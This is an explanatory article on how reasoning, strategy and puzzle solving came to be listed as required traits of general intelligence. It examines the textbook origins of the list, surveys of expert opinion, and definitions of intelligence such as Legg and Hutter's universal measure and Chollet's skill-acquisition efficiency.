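# Reasoning, strategy and puzzle solving as required traits of general intelligence, and how they are measured

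## The list of required traits and the terms used to discuss it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers dispute the exact threshold, and some think that existing systems have already reached an early form of it. Descriptions of AGI often include a list of what such a system must be able to do. In a widely repeated version, an AGI must:

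- reason, use strategy, solve puzzles and make judgements under uncertainty;
- represent knowledge, including common sense;
- plan;
- learn;
- communicate in natural language;
- combine these skills when a goal calls for it.

Each entry on the list is a trait, meaning a cognitive ability that people consider part of intelligence or necessary for it. One example is planning, which a person uses when working out the best order for five errands before leaving the house.

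Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* is one prominent place where the list appears. In July 2022 the article claimed "wide agreement among artificial intelligence researchers" that intelligence requires these traits. It now says only that researchers generally hold this view, and it applies the claim to AGI rather than to intelligence in general. The 2022 version also stated, a few lines above the list, that no definition of intelligence satisfies everyone. The two statements are compatible, since people can agree that a good knife must be sharp without agreeing on a definition of a good knife. But the claim of agreement still needs its own evidence.

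The evidence is a note in which the editors explain that they based the list on the topics covered by major AI textbooks. They cite Russell and Norvig (2003), Luger and Stubblefield (2004), Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1998), and Nilsson (1998), but no survey or statement by researchers about what intelligence requires.

### The textbook behind the list

Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* is the natural book to check because so many students have learned the subject from it. In the second edition, Russell and Norvig (2003) counted more than 600 universities and colleges that had adopted the first. Tsinghua University Press, which reprinted the second edition in 2006, put the number of universities above 900, and Pearson puts it above 1,500 for the fourth edition.

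The 2003 edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* has six parts between its introduction and conclusion: Problem Solving; Knowledge and Reasoning; Planning; Uncertain Knowledge and Reasoning; Learning; and Communicating, Perceiving, and Acting. These titles, rewritten as verbs, give most of the list in nearly the same order. The fourth edition rearranges the material but keeps nearly all of these subjects.

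| Item on the list | Second edition | Fourth edition |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Chapters 7–9, on logic and inference | Chapters 7–9, on logic and inference |
| Use strategy | "Search strategies" (chapters 3 and 4); "Optimal strategies" in games (chapter 6); game theory (in chapter 17) | "Search strategies" (chapter 3); games (chapter 6); game theory (in chapter 17) |
| Solve puzzles | "Toy problems", a few pages of chapter 3 | No heading |
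| Judge under uncertainty | A whole part, chapters 13–17 | A whole part, chapters 12–18 |
| Represent knowledge | Chapter 10 | Chapter 10 |
| Plan | A whole part, chapters 11 and 12 | Chapter 11 |
| Learn | A whole part, chapters 18–21 | A whole part, chapters 19–23 |
| Communicate in natural language | Chapters 22 and 23 | Chapters 24 and 25 |
| Combine skills toward a goal | Chapter 2, on intelligent agents | Chapter 2, on intelligent agents |

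Puzzle solving has the least support. Neither edition has a chapter on puzzles, and the nearest heading in the 2003 edition, "Toy problems", covers about three pages of a chapter on search. In their preface, Russell and Norvig explain problem solving with the examples of navigating across a country and playing chess. Puzzles are probably on the list because early AI researchers found them convenient for studying reasoning, and wrote programs that imitated the step-by-step reasoning people use on puzzles and in logical deduction. This history justifies writing about puzzles more than it justifies making them a separate requirement.

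The word "strategy" has two meanings in the book. A search strategy is a rule for choosing which possibility to examine next, such as always extending the shortest route found so far. In a game, a strategy is a plan that fixes a move for every reply an opponent might make. A person alone in a maze can manage with a search strategy, but a poker player has to reason about opponents who are also reasoning about the player. The list doesn't specify which of these abilities an AGI must have.

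The sources also differ on sensing and acting. Wikipedia lists them outside its main list, in a secondary group of other important capabilities. Russell and Norvig put perception and robotics in the same part of their book as communication and present both as serving an agent's goals. The contents pages give no reason to rank communication above the other two.

### What a table of contents can show

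Even a perfect match between the list and a textbook's contents would not show that AI researchers consider the listed traits necessary for intelligence. A textbook covers what a field has studied with enough success to teach. Russell and Norvig describe their primary aim as conveying the ideas that emerged from some fifty years of AI research, along with two thousand years of related work. A textbook may include a topic because a good algorithm exists, because industry uses it, or because it makes fair exam questions. The second edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in 2003, has a section called "The Internet Shopping World", but this doesn't mean that AI researchers at the time thought online shopping necessary for intelligence.

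By the fourth edition, that section was gone, planning had shrunk from a part to a chapter, and deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) had gained one chapter of its own and another on language. These changes reflect the rise and decline of particular methods, and it would be odd to read them as a change of mind about whether an intelligent system has to plan.

An ability might also be essential but have no chapter in Russell and Norvig's textbook, because nobody knows how to build it or because researchers have left it to psychologists. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties, drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Reasoning, learning and perception are on the list and are also topics in the textbook. Attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own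 thinking) are on the list but have no chapter in the textbook. The paper includes planning only as a component of "executive functions", and it has an entry for problem solving but none for strategy or puzzles. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) has a different list, drawn from the testing of human abilities.

Burnell and colleagues also give a reason for calling the entries requirements, whereas the textbook-based list gives none. They hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. This hypothesis can be tested and could prove false. They think it likely, however, that some aspects of human cognition will prove irrelevant to machines, and they offer their taxonomy as a starting point.

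Russell and Norvig come close to a list of requirements in one place, their discussion of the Turing test. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator asks written questions and tries to tell from the answers whether they came from a computer or a person. Russell and Norvig say Turing chose the test over a "long and perhaps controversial list of qualifications" for intelligence. They then list what a computer would need in order to pass: natural language processing, knowledge representation, automated reasoning and machine learning. A fuller version of the test, with video and physical objects, adds computer vision and robotics. The list includes reasoning but not strategy, puzzle solving or planning. It covers only the abilities needed for passing Turing's test, and Russell and Norvig treat it as a separate question whether a machine that passed would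 really be intelligent.

The same chapter gives reason to doubt a claim of wide agreement. Russell and Norvig sort the definitions of AI in eight textbooks into four groups, according to whether the system should think like a human, act like a human, think rationally or act rationally. They report that the human-centred and rationalist camps have both disparaged and helped each other. Two of the other books in Wikipedia's note, by Poole and colleagues and by Nilsson, supply the definitions for the group concerned with acting rationally. Russell and Norvig build their own book around agents that perceive and act. At least three of the four textbooks therefore lean the same way on a question that divided the field, so they are a poor sample of its opinion.

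The contents pages are still useful evidence. The founders of AI wanted to reproduce intelligence, and they and their successors chose topics with that in mind. Russell and Norvig quote a 1978 definition from Bellman that lists decision-making, problem solving and learning as activities people associate with human thinking. If a subject stays in the book through several editions, researchers presumably think it matters. But the contents pages don't show how many researchers think it is necessary, or what they think it is necessary for. Finding that out requires asking them, as several surveys have done.

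### Where the term AGI comes from

The books in the note are also limited as a source for the requirements of AGI because they date from 1998 to 2004, when few researchers used the term. Mark Gubrud introduced it in 1997 in a paper that discussed automated military production and operations. As Burnell and colleagues quote him, he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They would be able to gain general knowledge and reason with it, and could take on almost any part of an operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

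In 2001 Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the same phrase for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. Goertzel and Pennachin published it in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. Legg co-authored Burnell's paper, so this part of the history is partly his own account. The 2007 book describes AGI as systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were created.

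These early descriptions only partly overlap with the list. Gubrud asks for reasoning and the ability to acquire knowledge. Goertzel and Pennachin ask for problem solving and learning, as well as self-understanding, which is not on the list. Neither description mentions strategy or puzzles by name. Both emphasize the variety of problems and settings that a system can handle.

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, explains in *Artificial General Intelligence* that many of his colleagues saw AGI as the original AI. They added the word "general" to distinguish their work on systems with a wide range of abilities from programs built for specific problems, which had come to be called AI. A program that plays chess better than anyone alive but does nothing else would be one of these specialized programs. A system that could keep a firm's accounts, translate a contract and plan a house move, each as well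 as a capable person, would come much closer to what they had in mind.

Mainstream AI researchers did not widely accept this outlook at the time, so its supporters started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009. According to Wang, they agreed that intelligence should be studied as a whole with many facets, but not on how to define AGI or how to achieve it. When Wikipedia's editors changed their claim from one about intelligence to one about AGI, they kept citing textbooks from a period when most of the field was not trying to build an AGI and the minority who were trying did not agree on what it was.

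### From a trait to a score

It is hard to establish whether a system has one of these traits, because nobody can observe a trait directly. Psychologists use the word *construct* for a quality that they infer from behaviour. For example, people infer that someone is shy from their silence at a party, and an examiner infers reasoning ability from written answers.

To *operationalise* a construct is to turn it into something that people can observe and score. A researcher might operationalise reasoning ability as the number of valid conclusions that a person picks out in fifty short arguments. Turing's test does this for intelligence as a whole, and Russell and Norvig call it an operational definition because it replaces an open question about machines with whether an interrogator can tell them from people. Operationalising a construct makes it more precise, but the score on the fifty arguments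 will also depend on vocabulary and patience, and another researcher could have picked different arguments or a task without any.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A simple one would be two hundred sudoku grids, with one point for each grid completed correctly. If one system scores 150 and another scores 90, the first is clearly better at these sudokus, but it is much less clear that it is better at solving puzzles in general. Much of the argument about AI and general intelligence is about whether benchmark scores justify that kind of broader conclusion.

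Most of the systems in the current argument are language models or are built around one. A *language model* is an AI model trained to predict text. Given the words "the kettle has just boiled, so the water is", it assigns a high probability to "hot" as the next word. Developers usually train it further to answer questions, work through problems in steps and carry out actions on a computer.

As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Models have also largely solved many benchmarks that were hard for them in 2025. Low scores in papers from a few years ago reflect the systems of that time.

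## How far researchers agree on what intelligence includes

Psychologists and AI researchers largely agree that reasoning is part of intelligence. Most also include problem solving, and most researchers in AI and related fields included planning when a survey asked about it. The best evidence comes from surveys in which experts chose items from a prepared list. None of the three main surveys listed strategy or puzzles, so they didn't measure how many experts would have chosen either. The agreement looks much weaker in definitions that experts wrote themselves.

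### Psychologists and educators in 1984

Snyderman and Rothman (1987), in *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*, reported the largest of the three surveys. In September 1984 they posted a questionnaire to 1,020 social scientists and educators, chosen at random from the directories of scholarly organisations, with extra weight for groups likely to know most about intelligence testing. They received 661 completed copies and telephoned 40 of the nonrespondents. Most of these said they were too busy or felt unqualified, and only six objected to the questionnaire itself, so there was probably no large group of dissenters among those who didn't reply.

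One question listed 13 descriptions and asked respondents to tick each one they considered an important element of intelligence. Among those who answered, 99.3% ticked "abstract thinking or reasoning", 97.7% ticked "problem-solving ability" and 96% ticked "capacity to acquire knowledge". Memory came next with 80.5%, and six more items, including mental speed, general knowledge and creativity, got between 60% and 77%. Only 24% ticked goal-directedness, about the same share as ticked sensory acuity.

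Respondents were much more divided when Snyderman and Rothman asked whether psychologists and educators have reached a consensus on the kinds of behaviour they label intelligent. Only 53% agreed that they have, and 39.5% disagreed. This can be reconciled with the near-unanimous ticks because the list offered general terms, while the consensus question was about behaviour. Two respondents could both tick "problem-solving ability" and still disagree about whether a boy who mends his bicycle by trial and error has shown it.

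Rindermann, Coyle and Becker repeated the exercise online in *2013 survey of expert opinion on intelligence* (2013). They invited 1,237 people, mostly authors in journals that publish intelligence research and members of a society for the subject. Only 228 took part, and 70 finished. Some who declined wrote that the questions were poor or that majority votes could not establish the truth.

The respondents rated each element from 1 to 9, so their answers don't convert into percentages like those of 1984, but the order is similar. The top group contains reasoning, abstract thinking, problem solving, applying logic, understanding, and *g*, the statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. The bottom group contains creativity, sensory acuity and achievement motivation. The respondents, who were specialists publishing on intelligence,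 split 54 to 46 on whether "intelligence" and "cognitive ability" differ.

### AI and related researchers in 2024 and 2025

The psychologists answered questions about human intelligence. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey that comes closest to testing the claim about AI researchers. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 researchers completed the survey, which they found through mailing lists, social media or colleagues. The largest groups worked on natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics.

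Højer and colleagues asked respondents which of ten briefly defined criteria were relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". Generalisation, meaning handling new types of data and situations successfully, came first with 86%. Adaptability and reasoning each got 83%, knowledge acquisition 79%, problem solving 74% and planning 70%. Having a body came last with 23%. The choices hardly varied with field, occupation or career stage.

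The survey is good evidence that researchers in and around AI associate intelligence with reasoning. It is weaker evidence that they associate it with planning, since three in ten respondents did not tick planning even though they could tick as many items as they liked.

Two of the top three criteria, generalisation and adaptability, may also be the same idea. Respondents who chose one tended to choose the other. The correlation was 0.45, the highest for any pair, where 0 means the choices are unrelated and 1 means they always go together. The survey defined adaptability as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks, so a system seems unlikely to have much of one and little of the other. Reasoning had no strong correlation with either, so respondents seem to have treated it as separate.

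About 71% of the same people disagreed that the language-model systems of the time were intelligent, and about 60% expected to disagree about future systems built on similar technology. They ranked chatbots such as ChatGPT somewhere between ants and amoebas on a list of animals and machines. Senior researchers were the most sceptical, with 77% disagreeing that existing systems were intelligent, while 56% of students agreed.

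When Højer and colleagues asked which criteria current systems lacked, 59% of respondents selected reasoning, 58% planning, 55% adaptability, 54% generalisation and 32% problem solving. These are opinions about models available up to January 2025, nearly two years before the strongest models of December 2026.

The figures need careful interpretation even as a record of opinion at the time. Only 53% of respondents ticked "embodiment" as lacking in systems like ChatGPT, although these systems have no body. Many respondents evidently left a box blank without meaning that the system had that quality, so the 41% who did not tick reasoning as lacking did not necessarily think those models could reason.

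Højer and colleagues also asked which tests measure intelligence, and 62% of respondents said that no adequate test exists. Generalisation tests, which check how well a system performs on material unlike its training data, were the most popular, at 37%. Højer and colleagues include the ARC puzzles in this category. The Turing test, IQ tests, professional exams and broad sets of benchmark questions were all less popular.

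Experts surveyed in 1984 were more satisfied with their tests. Of those who thought reasoning important, only 20% told Snyderman and Rothman that common intelligence tests measured it badly. The figure was 27% for problem solving, 75% for adaptation to one's environment and 88% for creativity. But these experts were judging tests given to people. A researcher could accept that a reasoning test works well on schoolchildren and still doubt what it measures in a language model that has read thousands of similar tests.

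### How the wording affects the percentages

The surveys used different words for similar ideas, and some of the gaps between their results probably come from the words.

| Element | Psychologists and educators, 1984 | AI and related researchers, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 99.3% ("abstract thinking or reasoning") | 83% (logical inference) |
| Problem solving | 97.7% ("problem-solving ability") | 74% (solving specific problems "in a familiar domain") |
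| Acquiring knowledge | 96% ("capacity to acquire knowledge") | 79% (learning, understanding, or gaining knowledge and skills) |
| Adapting | 77.2% ("adaptation to one's environment") | 83% (making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks) |
| Generalising | No item | 86% (handling new types of data and situations) |
| Planning | No item | 70% (anticipating events and organising actions) |
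| Pursuing goals | 24% ("goal-directedness") | 55% (accomplishing defined objectives) |
| Sensing | 24.4% ("sensory acuity") | 63% (extracting and acting on useful information) |
| Strategy | No item | No item |
| Puzzles | No item | No item |

Problem solving shows the effect of wording most clearly. It was almost level with reasoning in 1984 but nine points behind in the later survey, where Højer and colleagues had restricted it to familiar domains. That definition covers an engineer who repairs the same model of boiler every week, but not someone opening a trick box for the first time. Respondents who thought of problem solving as dealing with something new had two options that fit better, adaptability and generalisation.

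The phrase "in a familiar domain" can explain at most part of the 24-point drop for problem solving. Reasoning fell by 16 points between the two surveys and acquiring knowledge by 17, though neither had a comparable restriction, which suggests that the later respondents ticked fewer items overall. The phrase may account for the remaining seven or eight points. A survey could check this by giving half its respondents the item with the phrase and the other half the item without it.

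The word "goal" also seems to have meant different things. The 1984 list included goal-directedness alongside achievement motivation, and a psychologist could easily have read it as a personality trait, such as determination. Højer and colleagues asked about achieving goals, which refers to success.

Strategy appears only in the later survey's definition of planning, as organising actions "based on a deliberate strategy". Respondents who selected planning were endorsing foresight and organisation. The definition doesn't mention an opponent, so their responses can't be counted as support for including the kind of strategy a poker player needs.

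### Definitions in the experts' own words

Experts agree much less when they define intelligence in their own words. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked 14 prominent American psychologists to do so. Arthur Jensen writes in *The g Factor* that they gave 14 different answers, hardly any of them alike. Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, while Edward Thorndike defined it as the ability to respond well, with truth or fact as the standard. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who had identified *g*, was exasperated by the symposium and called intelligence "a word with so many meanings that finally it has none". Jensen found that the contributors implicitly agreed on one point, that intelligence involves higher mental processes and excludes elementary ones such as sensation.

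Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the 1921 exercise in 1986 with about two dozen experts. The publisher's description of their book, *What is Intelligence?*, lists artificial intelligence among the fields represented. The editors compared the two sets of answers and concluded that "substantial disagreement on a single definition still abounds". Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, report that the editors needed 55 categories or combinations of categories to classify 24 definitions, and suspect that expert views had moved further apart since 1921.

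Other readers of the same answers find more common ground. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, note that the abilities to learn and to adapt to the environment were prominent both times, and that the 1986 experts added metacognition. In a later article, *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence*, Sternberg argues that the experts agree on the purpose of intelligence, which is adaptation, and that abilities such as reasoning and abstract thinking serve that purpose.

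Jensen and Sternberg can both be right, since people who reject one another's definitions may still return to the same themes. But adaptation is a very broad theme. In 1921, Terman repeated the complaint that defining intelligence as general adaptability gives no clue to the value of different kinds of adaptation. Such a definition also doesn't single out reasoning, because a good memory or a talent for making friends helps people adapt too.

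Thorndike's contribution to the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement* suggests why researchers seem to agree more on lists of what intelligence includes than on definitions. He guessed that people sorting human behaviour into intellect, character, skill and so on would agree in about 90% of cases, but very seldom if they had to draw an absolute boundary. Defining intelligence requires settling that boundary, which researchers don't have to do when they tick a clear case on a list.

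Thorndike also mentions puzzles, which is rare. He called thinking out verbal puzzles "indubitably intellectual" and remarked that the best child in a thousand at mental multiplication would not be the best at them. He plainly regarded puzzle solving as a sign of intellect, but he did not say that an intelligent person must be good at it.

Jensen concluded that psychologists should stop using the word "intelligence" for differences between people and should study specific abilities, which they can define and measure. James Flynn disagreed in *Can we define Intelligence?*, an exchange published in 2016. He accepted that scientific theories need measurable concepts, but thought psychologists still have to define intelligence itself. Jensen's advice is useful to anyone building a test, though the names of specific abilities can be just as hard to define as "intelligence".

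*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the largest set of existing definitions, with 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. None of the 71 mentions strategy or puzzles. Half of those in the first group mention reason or reasoning, but none of the 18 from AI researchers mentions reason, reasoning or planning. Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems" comes closest to the list of required traits. Nine of the AI researchers' definitions refer to goals. Legg and Hutter drew on these recurring features for their own formula, which concerns success at goals in many environments.

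An AI researcher may leave reasoning out of a one-line definition and still think it indispensable. Legg and Hutter argue that learning, adapting and understanding are implicit in their formula because an agent needs them to succeed in many environments, and someone could argue the same for reasoning. But these definitions mostly describe what an intelligent system achieves, not how it does so, so a machine that reached its goals in every setting by a process nobody would call reasoning would still satisfy most of them.

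Legg and Hutter gathered the definitions over several years from wherever they found them, so the collection is also not a survey. Some definitions are fragments of interviews, and several come from the 1921 symposium.

One definition in the first group closely resembles the list. In the 1990s, 52 experts on human intelligence signed a statement that intelligence involves "the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly", comprehend complex ideas and learn. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* (2022) describes agreement on this definition among experts in intelligence as widespread but not unanimous. Legg and Hutter also include Wikipedia's definition from October 2006, which has the same four abilities in the same order. This suggests that Wikipedia's editors borrowed from the psychologists. If so, some of the agreement that people credit to AI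 researchers may have begun among specialists in human testing.

### What a tick on the list means

Of the two surveys that counted ticks, Snyderman and Rothman's asked for important elements of intelligence, and Højer and colleagues' asked what was relevant to the respondent's use of the word. Neither asked whether an ability is required. An ability can be relevant without being required, as speed is for a footballer. Many of the 83% who ticked reasoning may think that nothing can be intelligent without it, but the survey doesn't show how many hold that view and how many regard reasoning as one consideration among several.

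A prepared list also makes agreement easier. Ticking an item takes little effort, and people may recognise an item as reasonable even if they would not have thought of it themselves. The form that Højer and colleagues used had no option for rejecting the whole idea of intelligence. One respondent, who considered the notion "deeply problematic", wrote of choosing some criteria "under duress", and those choices are included in the percentages.

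Sternberg used a different method in two earlier projects. For *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980), he and his co-workers asked people in a college library, outside a supermarket and at a railway station to write their own lists of typical behaviours. For *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (1985), he put a similar question to professors of art, business, philosophy and physics. When Sternberg and Kaufman later summarised how Americans in this line of research conceived of intelligence, they named practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence. Social competence was not on the list that Snyderman and Rothman used or on the one from Højer and colleagues. Asking AI researchers to write their own lists would make it clearer whether they think of reasoning without a prompt.

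Respondents may also tick the same word but mean different things by it. Højer and colleagues defined reasoning as "logical inference - deductive, abductive etc." Deduction means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, while abduction means choosing the most plausible explanation, as when someone sees a wet street and concludes that it has rained. One respondent might think of reasoning as strict proof and another as sensible guesswork. Both would tick the box, but they could reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain their respondents shared one definition, and suggest a separate survey on reasoning.

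They also think many researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by intelligence, because many of the 86 people who left the survey unfinished stopped just after the questions about their background. That is possible, though people also abandon online forms for more ordinary reasons. Only about 45% of respondents thought that more of their peers would agree than disagree with their notion of intelligence, and another 35% were unsure.

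### Whose agreement the surveys measured

The respondents to Højer and colleagues' survey were volunteers, who probably cared about the topic more than most. Of the 303, 240 worked or studied in academia and 59 worked in industry, and most had jobs in north-western Europe or North America. Only 16.2%, or roughly 50 people, counted creating intelligent technology among their research goals, so very few were trying to build the kind of system that the claim about AGI concerns. Those who did have this goal chose much the same criteria as everyone else, but were more willing to call existing systems intelligent.

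The Western bias could matter because ideas of intelligence differ between cultures. Sternberg and Kaufman describe research in which Chewa adults in Zambia emphasised cooperativeness, obedience and social responsibility. In Zimbabwe, the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, particularly in social relationships. Graduates in Hong Kong, however, considered nonverbal reasoning the most relevant skill for measuring intelligence, so the emphasis on reasoning is not purely Western. These studies mostly concern the general public, and AI researchers outside the West may well think like their Western colleagues. Højer and colleagues found no significant regional differences in the criteria people chose, but they had few respondents outside the West.

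Most other surveys of AI researchers don't ask what intelligence includes. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public which mental capacities are required for consciousness, sentience and agency. Forecasting surveys ask when advanced AI will arrive, and their results depend heavily on how they phrase the question, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. These surveys usually supply their own definition. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, told respondents to imagine a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A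 machine could meet the first definition and fall far short of the second, and neither mentions reasoning, strategy or puzzles.

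## Definitions of intelligence and the place of the traits in them

Reasoning could be a part of intelligence, a means to something else, or a sign that intelligence is present. A researcher who ticks "reasoning" on a survey form has not said which of these they mean, and four kinds of definition of intelligence give different answers.

| Intelligence is | Reasoning, strategy and puzzle solving are |
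|---|---|
| A set of abilities | Parts of intelligence |
| Success at goals in many environments | Means to success |
| Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Skills that a system acquires, or signs that it acquires skills well |
| Adaptation with limited knowledge and resources | Forms that adaptation takes |

### A set of abilities

The most direct way to define intelligence is to list its parts. In Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions, the entry from psychologist N. E. Haggerty reads "Sensation, perception, association, memory, imagination, discrimination, judgement and reasoning". Another psychologist, Anne Anastasi, describes intelligence as a composite of the abilities a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture. If a definition of this kind includes reasoning, a system that can't reason lacks part of intelligence, however well it does everything else.

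Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), calls the corresponding approach to AI "Function-AI", because it treats intelligence as a set of mental functions, such as reasoning and learning. He observes that most AI textbooks, including Russell and Norvig's, follow it. He objects that researchers who study each function alone make assumptions that conflict when someone tries to combine the results, and that the function they produce may differ from the human ability of the same name. In machine learning, for example, "learning" usually means running an algorithm on training data until it produces a finished model, whereas a cook keeps learning with every meal.

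A list of abilities also needs a reason for including some and leaving out others. Haggerty gives no reason, and Anastasi gives one, but under her definition an ability could be part of intelligence in one country and not in another.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a further problem with judging machines by tests of human abilities. A bundle of separate programs for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless for anything else. Someone who defines intelligence as a set of abilities can reply that the bundle passes tests of reasoning without being able to reason. But they then have to explain what reasoning is apart from passing such tests, which a list of abilities doesn't do.

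### Success at goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across "a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and guesses differently. According to Legg and Hutter, this framework seems to fit any game, problem or test.

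Their formula for an agent's intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
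- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up".
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

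E contains infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gives 58 for the fifth.

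The formula contains no term for reasoning or planning, so these abilities raise an agent's score only where they bring in more reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom gets a small reward every turn. Climbing earns nothing at first, but sliding down on the next turn earns a much larger reward. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, apart from any random moves, while one that considers the next two rewards climbs and scores higher.

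Skill at strategy in a single game adds very little to a system's score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. They reason that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher because it could exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

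#### A toy case with three environments

Suppose that only three environments exist, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the other two, so its score is 0.5. Agent B earns nothing in the first and the full reward in the other two, so its score is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. A is rated more intelligent, although B succeeds in twice as many environments.

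The result depends on the reference machine, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. If a programming language has a built-in command for chess, a description of chess in that language is very short. On a second reference machine, the three environments might have complexities of 3, 1 and 2 bits.

| | Weight on the first machine | Weight on the second machine | Agent that succeeds |
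|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0.5 | 0.125 | A |
| Second environment | 0.25 | 0.5 | B |
| Third environment | 0.125 | 0.25 | B |
| Score of agent A | 0.5 | 0.125 | |
| Score of agent B | 0.375 | 0.75 | |

Now B comes out as more intelligent, though neither agent has changed.

Mathematicians can limit this effect but can't remove it. Any reference machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to any complexity. The addition hardly matters for a very long description, but the simplest environments dominate Legg and Hutter's sum, and a translation program of only 10 bits can change their weights by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

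Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change how their measure ranks agents. They expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but in 2007 they knew of no elegant way to choose one. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) cites a more damaging result, published by Jan Leike and Hutter in 2015, that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal on this measure.

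#### Why nobody can calculate the score

Nobody can calculate exact scores, even after choosing a reference machine, because no program can calculate K in every case. If such a program existed, somebody could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings of 0s and 1s and prints the first one whose complexity is more than a million bits. This second program might be a few thousand bits long. Since it produces the string, the string's complexity would be at most a few thousand bits, which contradicts the calculated value of more than a million.

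Researchers can often find a short program that produces an object, which shows that the object's complexity is no higher than the program's length. Ruling out a shorter program is difficult because some candidates run for a very long time, and no method can determine in every case whether a program will eventually stop.

Legg and Hutter therefore present their formula as a definition and leave a practical test to later work. Legg and Veness made one attempt in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). An earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, which Legg and Hutter describe, makes the calculation possible by replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. People taking the test continue sequences such as "a, d, g, j".

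#### Objections to the measure

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. The choice of weights matters because it determines the ranking in the toy case. A critic who dropped the weights would need another way to add up infinitely many results.

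Wang objects that Legg and Hutter's measure ignores limits on time and computing power. The agent that would score highest, which Hutter calls AIXI, considers every computable environment that fits its experience and works out the best action across all of them. Wang points out that people don't usually regard trying every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem, and that intelligence tests have time limits. Legg and Hutter answer that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

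Both sides describe ordinary usage accurately. People ignore brain size when they judge intelligence, but they notice when one student needs a week for a problem that another solves in ten minutes. So the rat example shows that some resources are irrelevant, but not whether time is one of them.

### Efficiency in acquiring new skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it and could probably have learned many other things, whereas a chess program's skill may come entirely from the intelligence of its programmers.

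François Chollet, who worked at Google at the time, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising. His full formula averages over tasks and over the ways that training might go, and weights each task by its value. In simplified form, the contribution of each task is:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

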